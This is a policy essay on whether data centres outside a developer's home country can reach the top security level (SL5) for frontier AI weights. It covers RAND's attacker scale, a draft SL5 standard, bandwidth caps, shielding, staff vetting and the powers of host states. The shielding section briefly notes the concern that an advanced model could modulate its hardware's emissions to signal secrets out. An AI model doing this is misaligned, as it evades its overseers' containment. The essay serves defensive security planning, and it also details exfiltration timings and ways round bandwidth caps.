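# Whether the strongest protection for frontier AI weights can be achieved at data centres abroad

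## Frontier weights, security levels and data centres abroad

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. Their developers train and run them in large data centres, and now plan some of the largest outside their home countries. Every data centre that trains a model or uses it to answer users' questions needs a working copy of its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to want a copy, so security researchers have proposed a scale of protection for weights. Its highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. Researchers and officials disagree about whether a developer could reach SL5 at a data centre abroad.

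### Model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as a set of files. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them, over months of computation on very large collections of text and other data, until the model's outputs become useful.

The leading American developers do not publish the size of those files, but models that anyone may download give a fair idea. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model released in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (a near-synonym for weights) in a format that takes about half a byte for each, or roughly 1.4 terabytes in total. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the actual download size as 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a single consumer hard drive. Sending the whole model out of a building would take about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit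 per second, or about two weeks over one limited to ten megabits per second.

Sources differ on whether the size of frontier weights favours the thief or the defender. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, regard weights as comparatively easy to steal because they are compact and a thief can use them without understanding the algorithms behind them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the starting point for most work on the subject, the American research organisation RAND argues that their size helps the defender, who can watch for a transfer of terabytes and block it. The defender keeps that advantage only while controlling every way out of the building, including what people carry in their pockets and what leaves in delivery vans.

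A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of producing them. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Patel and colleagues, writing a year later, put the full cost of an advanced model, including data and salaries, in the billions of dollars. According to RAND, the thief still needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the network's layers fit together. Many employees know the architecture, it is simple enough to memorise, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

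A thief who has copied the weights can use the model without the developer's permission, and nobody can recall the copy. Ordinary customers send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request, record it or close the account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on private machines and alter it by further training. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, makes this point about weights that a developer has released on purpose, and it applies equally to stolen weights.

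### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to get at a model's weights. These range from unpatched software and stolen passwords through bribery and tampered equipment to armed break-in and military takeover. The researchers then sorted attackers into levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reprints the definitions and applies the scale to research secrets.

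| Operational capacity | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million |
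| OC4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The top institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Attackers at OC4 and above also have a state's resources. RAND's examples are legal cover and the interception of communications infrastructure. Both matter a good deal for a data centre abroad, because the host government writes the law and licenses the telephone company.

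Each security level should stop the attacker category with the same number, from OC1 at SL1 to OC5 at SL5. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it. Discussions of state espionage refer to the upper three levels.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in view | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies at their normal level of effort | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |
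| Frequency | No figure | The top states can each run more than 100 a year | Rare, even for those states |
| Strength of the claim | Likely to thwart them | Likely to thwart most of them | Could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |
| Independent layers of security | Two | Four | Eight |

As the row on the strength of the claim shows, RAND's wording grows more cautious as the attacker grows stronger. SL5 requires only a plausible case that the system would defeat most operations at that level. A site abroad fails the standard if its defenders cannot make that case, not merely because someone can describe an attack that would succeed.

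RAND's experts disagreed about how secure frontier weights can be made. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible anywhere, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

The most detailed attempt to change that comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts RAND's definition of the most capable attacker nearly unchanged. This attacker has about 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion, and state infrastructure and access that took decades to build. Because of that existing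 access, the attacker may already have an agent at a supplier or a tap on a cable when a data centre opens.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. They mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. Its best model would be worth more for internal research than for serving customers, and a state that stole the model could use it to build the next one. The draft standard applies only to "covered models", those that each company decides are dangerous or valuable enough to need this protection. A data centre abroad that serves only weaker models may therefore not need SL5.

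### Why companies build abroad, and where

An offshore site here means a data centre outside the country where the model's developer is based. The developer's country is the home state, and the country where the data centre is located is the host state. These terms apply regardless of who owns the data centre. If an American company wholly owned a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would still be the host state.

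The main reason to build abroad is time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double the American price for electricity to open a year sooner. The United States is not slow by international standards and shares the top of Carnegie's ranking with the UAE, but one year of added delay would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Brookings (2026), in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, lists possible causes of such a delay: queues for grid connections, permits, shortages of equipment and construction workers, and local opposition, which has led some counties to suspend new data centres and several state legislatures to consider doing the same. Data centres near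 foreign users also respond to those users faster. Another reason to build abroad is finance. Patel and colleagues argue that Gulf investors can finance data centres more cheaply than American technology companies can. Gulf money also goes directly to AI developers, so a host state may end up owning part of a company whose data centre it hosts. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn of 2026, and regional funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

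The best-known offshore project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025 with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full size it could draw as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start up during 2026. The rest may be spread across the country instead of built on a single campus, according to four people cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, the Emirati company in charge, says that work is going as planned. The same report notes that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is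 the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, which has more bearing on the security of weights than the layout of the sites.

Saudi Arabia has the next most ambitious plans. Its state-backed company Humain intends to build more than 6 gigawatts and hopes to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). *nowhere to hide*, from the commentary newsletter Power Shift Chronicles, gives 2034 as the date for the full target and counts only about 250 megawatts as concrete in 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announcements of a gigawatt or more outside the Gulf, in India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, and expects clusters of that size in France and Portugal by 2031. Most of this capacity is only planned, but the possible hosts already differ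 widely. Some are old military allies of the United States with independent courts, and others are monarchies where the ruling family also runs the AI company.

### Theft, diversion and destruction

Public debate about these projects often conflates the theft of weights, the diversion of chips and the destruction of the site.

Someone who steals weights takes a copy. The developer still has the original, every machine still works, and the developer may never find out.

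Chip diversion means the hardware itself ends up with someone who should not have it. Patel and colleagues, who discuss diversion and weight theft as separate risks, quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that preventing diversion is not difficult because an inspector can visit the data centre and count the server racks. That check would reveal a missing server but not a copied file. Chips can also be misused without being moved, and without anyone stealing an American company's weights. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher on semiconductors, told the newsletter Transformer in late 2024 that a Gulf state could sell China access to its chips over the internet, or train models on them and send China the results.

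Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, so the destruction of a site is no longer only a theoretical worry. Such an attack can cost billions and interrupt service for months, but it does not give the attacker the model weights, and the developer still has them if it keeps copies elsewhere.

Protecting a data centre from attack and protecting its weights from theft also require different measures, which can conflict. Spreading a campus over many locations makes sense as a defence against missiles, but if each location holds frontier weights, it also gives spies more buildings, guards and technicians to target. A government that seizes a data centre by force gets the chips immediately and may get the weights too. RAND's scale measures only protection against the theft or copying of weights, so a site could in principle reach SL5 and still be an easy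 target for a drone.

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country trying to take the weights in secret. RAND warns that organisations will have a significantly harder time if they are based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. A developer from a country without that history can face the same difficulty if it builds abroad. The host state need not be one of the few capable of an OC5 operation, because it could help a state that is, or choose not to intervene. Hosts differ widely in their ability and willingness to do this. The question is whether a site on another state's territory can meet SL5, and whether the answer depends on which state it is.

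## What the top security level demands of a site

Two documents describe what SL5 would require of a building and its staff. RAND's 2024 benchmark lists security measures against OC5 operations. The draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It keeps the catalogue's wording and adds the values and instructions that frontier AI would need. A preview of the web edition, updated in June 2026 under the same version number, lists 43 controls. Both editions cover only what takes years to prepare, mainly buildings, hardware and staff, so a site that followed every line would still need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

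Neither document groups its controls by who must carry them out. This hardly matters at a domestic site, because the same government licenses guards, runs customs and can investigate an employee's past. At a site abroad, two governments split those powers, and the operator has no authority over either.

### The layout of an SL5 site

Under the draft, every machine that can access protected information must be in a Red Zone, a hardened space modelled on the rooms where American intelligence agencies keep their secrets. The rules for those rooms are called ICD 705, after the directive they come from. A Red Zone has sound insulation, walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, and interlocking doors that stop one person from following another through. It has no windows, except sealed and shielded ones where a safety code requires them. Areas with no network path to protected information are called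 Black Zones and may be in the same building.

The machines in the Red Zones form an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to any outside network. Its most sensitive part is the weight enclave. Training, answering prompts, fine-tuning and some research on a model's inner workings need direct access to the weights, so they happen inside the enclave. Machines there run only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively. Experiments that AI models devise and carry out themselves run in confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 network.

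Each weight enclave must fit in a single physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, and anything too large for an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Training one model across several sites usually requires exchanging large updates constantly, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule may make such training infeasible. They suggest only one alternative, which they call speculative, of synchronising the sites once a day by carrying drives between them. If the owners of a Gulf campus spread it across the country to survive missile attacks, it would contain several separate enclaves, and a developer could not train a covered model across them in the usual way.

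An air gap also prevents ordinary customers from using the models. In *Security*, a talk, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open problem whether developers could keep serving models to users at SL5. The draft, from the following year, provides only for internal use. Faster responses for foreign users are therefore not a reason to build an SL5 site abroad, though earlier access to electricity still is. RAND allows for a public service only from sealed devices that would run a model without ever releasing its weights, and in 2024 it knew of no working example.

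Sorted by who has to act, the main controls in the two documents fall into three groups.

| Control | What it requires | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap and weight enclaves | No outside network, one facility per enclave, a cap on outbound traffic | Operator |
| Emissions shielding and conditioned power | Shielded rooms and racks, filtered supply lines, no wireless devices | Operator |
| Work in pairs | Two staff of the top tier present at all times, escorts for everyone else | Operator |
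| Construction | A complete enclosure to ICD 705 | Operator and host state |
| Guards and alarms | Armed guards, response within 5 or 15 minutes | Operator and host state |
| Inspected hardware | X-rays and electrical tests before first use and at intervals | Operator and host state |
| Vetted staff | Deep background checks, repeated about once a year | Operator and home state |
| Trusted suppliers | Equipment that the national security community recommends | Home state |
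| Counterintelligence support | Protection of key staff against threats and recruitment | Home state, with the host's consent |

### Controls the operator can meet alone

An operator needs no permit or outside help to air-gap its own machines, divide them into enclaves, sign its software, or require two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. These measures work the same way in any country as long as the operator keeps physical control of the equipment.

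The top level also requires shielding, which is expensive. Computers give off radio waves and sound, and the current they draw varies with what they compute, so someone nearby can sometimes use these signals to reconstruct secrets. TEMPEST is the American government's name for this kind of spying and for the defences against it. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. They require shielding around each Red Zone, and power conditioning to stop anyone from inferring the machines' activity from the power line. Racks in a weight enclave must have their own enclosures, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

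All of this equipment stands inside the operator's walls. The host affects it only through the site's surroundings, because the shielding a building needs depends partly on how close a listener can get. The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels. There is a good case for the full figure at a site abroad, where the operator has little say over who rents nearby buildings. The shielding also has to be in the plans from the start. According to FAI's gap analysis, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified settings, so a developer that rents space in an ordinary commercial hall should not expect to find them.

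The third control in this group is a staffing rule. The draft divides employees into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including equipment vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort, and the site logs everything they do. Keeping two people there around the clock takes nine employees working forty-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or escort duty. An operator can adopt this rule in any country but cannot make a police officer or fire inspector with a legal right of entry follow it.

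### The outbound bandwidth cap

The cap on outbound traffic is the clearest example of a control that an operator can implement alone. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave the weight enclave, even if nobody notices a theft in progress. The cap's effectiveness depends on the weights being much larger than anything the enclave legitimately needs to send.

The time a thief needs to copy a model is the size of the file divided by the transfer rate. A model of 2 terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 185 days at 1 megabit per second and about five years at 100 kilobits per second. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a limit on the rate according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave a completely isolated network by any route, and its SL4 benchmark suggests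 limiting network output to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year.

RAND also warns that a thief may not need the whole file. A copy with only four bits per weight performs decently, and part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might be dangerous. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume an effective size no more than a tenth of the real one. A thief gains less from compression if the developer already stores the model at about four bits per weight, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3.

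| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 19 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (about 150 kilobits per second) | 40 months | 4 months |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 6 months |
| 5 percent of the model's size a year (about 25 kilobits per second) | 20 years | 2 years |

A cap of 1 megabit per second may delay theft of the weights by less than three weeks. For a 2-terabyte model, the SL4 limit is tighter than the SL5 limit, and it still applies at SL5 because SL5 includes every SL4 measure.

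RAND's experts argued heatedly over such bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little hindrance to work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. How much a limit hinders work depends largely on what the enclave is for. A limit of 100 kilobits per second lets through roughly 2,000 English words a second, shared by everyone outside the enclave. That would be plenty for a few hundred researchers reading a model's answers, but very little for a large population of AI agents writing code all day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and combining results before they leave the enclave.

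The bandwidth cap does not stop a thief from carrying the weights out of the building. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second can copy two terabytes of weights in just over half an hour. A thief who copies them and leaves within an hour has moved them at an average of about 4.4 gigabits per second, more than 4,000 times the 1-megabit-per-second limit. A thief can also take a whole server without copying anything, but might then have to defeat the protection built into the chips to read the weights. An intruder with enough time can also bypass the cap by running a second cable around the device that enforces it.

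RAND's top security level includes physical rules to stop anyone from taking the weights out of the site. Staff remove or disable ports, antennas and other means of communication, and leave phones and other unauthorised devices outside. Every week or so they inspect the machines for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. When they have to take data out, several people must approve it, and the storage medium may hold at most a hundredth of the model's size, which is 20 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. These rules depend on the guards and staff who enforce them, and at a site abroad those people work under another state's law.

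### Controls that need the host's cooperation

The operator can specify an ICD 705 enclosure, but building one requires permits, local utilities and, in most places, local contractors and inspectors. Every duct, pipe and power line that crosses a Red Zone wall must leave the barrier intact. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts and needs industrial cooling has far more of these crossings than a secure meeting room, and some of its systems may also serve other buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list isolating shared power, cooling and fire suppression among their unsolved problems. Construction belongs in this group because the host can approve the plans, demand changes, or send people to inspect the work.

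The draft takes its two limits on alarm response time from ICD 705. Guards must arrive within five minutes if protected material is left out in the room, and within fifteen if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. Racks of running servers fit the first case better. The draft does not say who must respond. An operator's own on-site guards could arrive within five minutes in any country, and RAND calls for several armed guards on duty at all times. But the host country's law determines whether a private company may arm its guards, and whether they may search a technician on the way out or detain an intruder. If the attackers outnumber the guards, reinforcements will come from the local police or army.

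The draft calls for radiographic, material and electrical tests of critical components, before first use and periodically afterwards. It also calls for the operator to test a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work. The test equipment works the same in every country, but inspection is a weak substitute for knowing where the hardware has been, and servers for a site abroad pass through a foreign customs service and often a foreign haulier. A large site also has far more boards than anyone can X-ray. If ten have been altered and the operator examines one board in a hundred at random, the chance of finding even one altered board is about 10 percent. Better odds require either much more inspection or a host country that lets sealed shipments through unopened.

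If a developer trains a covered model at home and wants to run it at an SL5 site abroad, the weights must also cross the border, and the draft's rules leave little choice but to send them on encrypted drives, with a new set for each new version. Encryption should make a seized or copied drive useless so long as the keys travel separately, but the host country can still delay or confiscate the shipment.

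Two smaller controls also belong in this group. The first requires all traffic leaving the Red Zone from a weight enclave to run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when it is encrypted. This is stricter than the US government's rule for secure rooms. The operator can lay the conduit across its own campus but needs permission to cross a public road. The second is RAND's rule that there must be no backup means of access to the keys that protect the weights, so anyone who loses a key permanently loses the data. A host country that requires companies to keep data accessible to the police could make it illegal to follow this rule.

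How closely a site can monitor its employees depends on local law. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the monitoring they want is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. Foreign labour or privacy laws could hinder it just as easily, although some host countries will have looser rules than California.

### Controls that need the home state's powers

A company cannot check applicants' answers about their past against intelligence files. The draft's vetting starts with a long questionnaire modelled on the form for American security clearances, and the company checks the answers against sources open to private employers. The two highest tiers also require interviews with the applicant and with referees, and SenL-5 staff are screened again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and say that developers may need the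 government's help.

The SL5 Task Force's June text, *Personnel Screening*, is more definite and offers two ways to vet people who may enter a weight enclave unescorted. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates them and decides whether to approve them. This gives the strongest assurance but may require new legal authority. The other is the private SenL system, which developers can run without the government, though it would work much better if officials shared information.

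Existing American rules would mostly close the government path to local staff. RAND's benchmark is protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence. Under a Pentagon checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), people who are not US citizens can receive limited access to secret and confidential material, but none to top secret material. Even the US government's power to vet foreigners can depend on the host country. Where investigators cannot fully cover a foreigner's background, the checklist calls for a polygraph unless the host country's law forbids it.

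Thiergart argued in 2025 that American clearance procedures are too slow for the AI industry, and that the industry has too many foreign technical employees to switch to an all-US-citizen staff in time. Developers face this problem at home too, but it is worse abroad, because the most convenient technicians to hire are citizens of the host state. The home state may not be able to see their records, and their families live within the host state's reach. The operator can either bring in cleared staff from home or rely on private vetting and accept a weaker claim to SL5.

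Governments also know which equipment to trust. RAND wants any hardware that a developer does not build itself to come from sources continuously vetted by well-informed bodies, such as those on a short list from the national security community. In the draft, links between facilities run through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues would prefer devices that the National Security Agency has certified to its highest grade, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The team is not sure that any such arrangement can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states.

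The remaining items in this group are advice and protection. The published specifications for secure rooms are incomplete, so RAND tells developers to consult the government for the rest. It also recommends bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material, to make them harder to threaten or extort. Home-state officers can brief a technician before a posting abroad. Once the technician is there, the officers can investigate an approach or offer physical protection only as far as the host state allows.

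Several proposals would make the home state's role much larger. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the United States can adopt SL5 if it needs to. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher's *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. Such a programme could supply most of what the third group needs, but it would not give the home state authority over a foreign customs service or police force.

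### What the draft leaves open about foreign sites

The draft neither permits nor forbids SL5 sites abroad. An SL5 network may span several distant facilities, including remote offices, and every facility must meet every requirement. The only example location is San Francisco. The draft addresses location in terms of fences and controlled ground, which should influence the choice of site, but has no separate rule for places where another government has the power to search, arrest or expropriate.

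Some of the gaps appear in the draft's own list of open questions. Thiergart and colleagues ask how to screen non-US citizens and staff at international offices to an equivalent standard, and whether a company that certifies itself provides meaningful assurance. ICD 705 rooms normally need government accreditation, but the draft assigns that job to a company's chief security officer or site security manager. RAND also considers government accreditation unnecessary.

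As the text stands, an American developer could declare a data centre compliant with only its own security officer's signature, whether the site is in Abu Dhabi or Texas. If Congress gave it the authority, the US government could send its own inspectors to check the Texas site, but they would also need the host country's permission to enter the one in Abu Dhabi.

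## The arguments that an offshore site is harder or impossible to secure

The host state's power over who enters a data centre supports two arguments against keeping frontier weights abroad. The first is that no site on another state's soil can meet SL5. The second is only that such a site is more likely to lose its weights than an equally well-built site at home. The arguments rest on different evidence, and the second could be true even if a foreign site can meet SL5.

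### The two arguments

The argument that SL5 is impossible abroad has three premises:

1. An SL5 site must hold against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.
2. A host state can get lasting physical access to the machines, for itself or for another state.
3. Nothing now available keeps weights secret from so capable an attacker with that kind of access.

If all three are true, an offshore site cannot meet SL5. So far this gives little reason to prefer domestic sites, because nobody has reached SL5 anywhere. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand such attackers. The argument would give a stronger reason if it showed that SL5 would remain out of reach abroad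 after developers had achieved it at home.

SL5 requires only a plausible claim to thwart most top-priority operations, so the host country's access defeats that claim only if most of the operations the developer expects could exploit that access. An American developer probably expects most of them to come from one or two rival states, so much depends on the host's relations with those rivals.

The argument that a foreign site is harder to secure is that attackers can try everything there that they would try at home, such as hacking software, bribing staff and tampering with equipment, and the host country's powers give them further routes to the weights. This argument doesn't depend on any premise about top-tier states or hardware. RAND supports the reasoning, observing that different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the weights, and that extra spending against one kind does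 not make up for gaps in the defence against another. The conclusion only compares the two sites, so both might meet SL5, or neither might.

### RAND's caveat about states on their own soil

The best-known support for both arguments is RAND's warning that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power at home, by hacking or by physical means. This is the last of six reasons why RAND's 2024 study may understate the threat, since most of its analysis assumes a foreign state acting in secret.

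RAND does not call the task impossible in such countries. It judges a state by its record of behaviour at home rather than its technical skill or alliances. It names no countries and does not estimate how much harder the task becomes. The passage also concerns organisations based in those countries, so applying it to an American company's site in the Gulf goes beyond what RAND wrote. That extension is reasonable, since the host's officers can reach the machines wherever the company is headquartered.

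RAND's experts rated each attack route from 1 to 5 according to how likely a single operation was to succeed with it. The rating combines whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. A host state can exploit a weakness more easily and at less risk, because its officers do not have to cross a border or fear the local police, and they may arrive with valid papers. The experts had a foreign service in mind when they rated planting a device or extorting an employee, so those ratings are probably too low for a host state.

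The experts behind RAND's ratings mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human agents, where a host has its largest advantage. The ratings are therefore least reliable for the attacks that matter most at a site abroad.

### Who has urged caution, and who thinks location is manageable

Researchers who have warned about foreign sites have mostly argued that these are harder to secure. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer in late 2024 that companies should expect it to be "significantly harder" to secure weights adequately if they build abroad. Pilz told the same newsletter that China would find it a lot easier to steal models trained there, partly because the United States has more limited intelligence capabilities abroad to investigate and prevent theft. By this argument, the developer would lose some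 of its protection against ordinary spies even if the host were completely honest.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a harder line the same year in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the national interest requires the largest clusters to be in the United States, not in Middle Eastern autocracies that offer cheap power. Building them there, he warned, would risk theft of the weights and leave critical national security assets at the mercy of dictators. The second worry is about leverage and would remain even if the weights were perfectly safe.

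Others reply that the United States can manage the risk by choosing what to host in each country. Brookings lists theft, foreign legal powers, dependence on the host and physical attack as risks, but concludes that none of them necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable. It expects the acceptability of a site to depend on who operates it, what runs there and how closely the host's aims match American ones. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, with Britain and Australia as trusted partners. The Gulf states would get secure data centres under safeguards that keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power.

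Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, also prefer dependable allies to sole reliance on Gulf autocracies. They point out that a host country does not automatically control the models a foreign company trains in its territory. But they add that a government can more easily inspect and regulate a company that has sunk capital there than one that serves it from another continent.

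Supporters of the Gulf projects usually attach conditions. Patel and colleagues expect the deals to bring both Gulf states closer to the United States if Washington enforces tight security protocols. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, also describes the projects as a source of American influence, but calls that influence fragile and warns that without enforceable compliance the sites could become conduits for adversaries. Both sources consider whether the risk is worth taking. A government could accept that risk for a site that reaches only SL3 or SL4, so their case for building abroad does not answer the claim that SL5 is impossible there.

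### Whether the host counts as a top-tier attacker

RAND defines SL5 by the attackers a site must withstand, which are the most capable states. The disagreement is over whether a given host country is one of those states or can mount the same kind of attack.

RAND's scale fits host states awkwardly because it combines an attacker's money, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and existing access into a single number, and each level includes everything the lower levels can do. A host may have modest hackers but excellent access. RAND acknowledges the simplification and tells readers to pick the closest category and adjust for the differences. It also notes that a state with existing capabilities spends far less on one more operation than the full cost of building those capabilities. A host already has many of them on its own territory, including police, border posts and a telephone network.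 A country that could never run an OC5 operation in Texas might therefore manage something close to one at home.

How close depends on the part the host plays, and there are three possibilities.

A host could steal the weights for its own use. Few hosts have top-tier skills, and those that depend on American technology have a lot to lose. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive and that the hardware comes from foreign supply chains. A host caught stealing would be left with an ageing model and might receive no more chips. This deterrent is weaker for the models SL5 is mainly meant to protect, because a model that can do AI research might help the thief build a successor.

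A host could act as an accomplice, helping another state steal the weights by letting a team into the building, handing over the plans or failing to investigate. With the host's access and the other state's expertise, the two can be a top-tier attacker even if the host has hardly any hackers. The host does not need to be able to run the model either, since the other state can reward it with money, weapons or diplomatic support.

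A third state may also have agents inside the host's security services. It would then learn what those services know about the site's guards, layout and local technicians, and might even get a compromised official to order an inspection. Threatening the host's leaders with the loss of chips does not help here, because they did not choose to spy on the site. Even a loyal and competent host is vulnerable. RAND counts several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Unlike the host, however, the third state cannot openly send in the police, and it loses its access if the host finds the agent.

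The distinction affects which remedy is needed. A treaty with penalties can deter a would-be thief or accomplice, but protection against infiltration depends on how good the host is at catching spies.

### Covert access and seizure

The premise that a host can get lasting physical access covers two very different operations.

| | Covert access | Seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the host | Small unless someone discovers it | Large and immediate: broken relations, loss of chips and updates |
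| Warning for the operator | None if it succeeds | Often a political crisis beforehand, then minutes or hours |
| Deniability | Good, especially through a contractor or recruited employee | None |
| Time with the hardware | Short visits, or a hidden device that stays in place | As long as the host likes |
| Condition of the machines | Running, with keys loaded | Possibly switched off, with keys erased |

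RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, meaning long-running intrusions by highly capable groups, go undiscovered for years. During that time, an intruder may be able to copy each new version of a model. But staying hidden limits what the intruder can do, because the machines have to keep working and show no marks. A technician who secretly works for the host can attach a small device during maintenance, but cannot cut open a processor or take a rack to a laboratory for a month without somebody noticing.

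A seizure removes those limits. The host's specialists can dismantle any of the equipment and destroy a hundred chips while learning how to read one. By then, though, the staff or an automatic system may have erased the keys, leaving only encrypted files. Getting the weights therefore depends on taking control before the defenders can react.

The premise is therefore true in a weaker sense than it first appears. Any government can enter a building on its territory. If it enters covertly, it reaches running machines but has to handle them gently. If it seizes the site, it can take the machines apart but might not get the keys. A patient host could combine the two, using months of covert access to learn where the keys are and how the alarms work, then seizing the site with a plan to stop the erasure. A site that relies on warning should assume the host has prepared in this way, which is a strong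 reason not to make erasure wait for a manager's approval.

### What would refute the premise about hardware

The remaining premise is that nothing a developer can install today keeps weights secret from a top-tier attacker with lasting physical access. Thiergart and colleagues provide some support for this, noting that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, mentions highly sensitive national security environments as places where a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area inside current processors, does not provide enough protection. It proposes dedicated hardware that would guard the weights.

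Thiergart and colleagues already require chips that protect covered models when someone physically attacks the hardware. This requirement applies to a site in Texas too, and a developer that fully met it would have largely refuted the premise. However, more depends on the chip abroad, where its resistance to attack may be nearly the only protection left if the host turns hostile, than at home, where it backs up guards, vetted staff and a friendly police force.

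A convincing refutation would require a test in which independent specialists, as skilled as those of a leading intelligence agency, had the same access as a host and still failed to recover the weights. They would need running machines, spare chips to destroy and months of undisturbed time. Surviving a few published attacks would prove much less, because SL5 protection has to hold against attackers who are years ahead of public knowledge. It would be enough for the hardware to reliably erase its keys before anyone could read them, or to delay the attackers until the model had lost its value.

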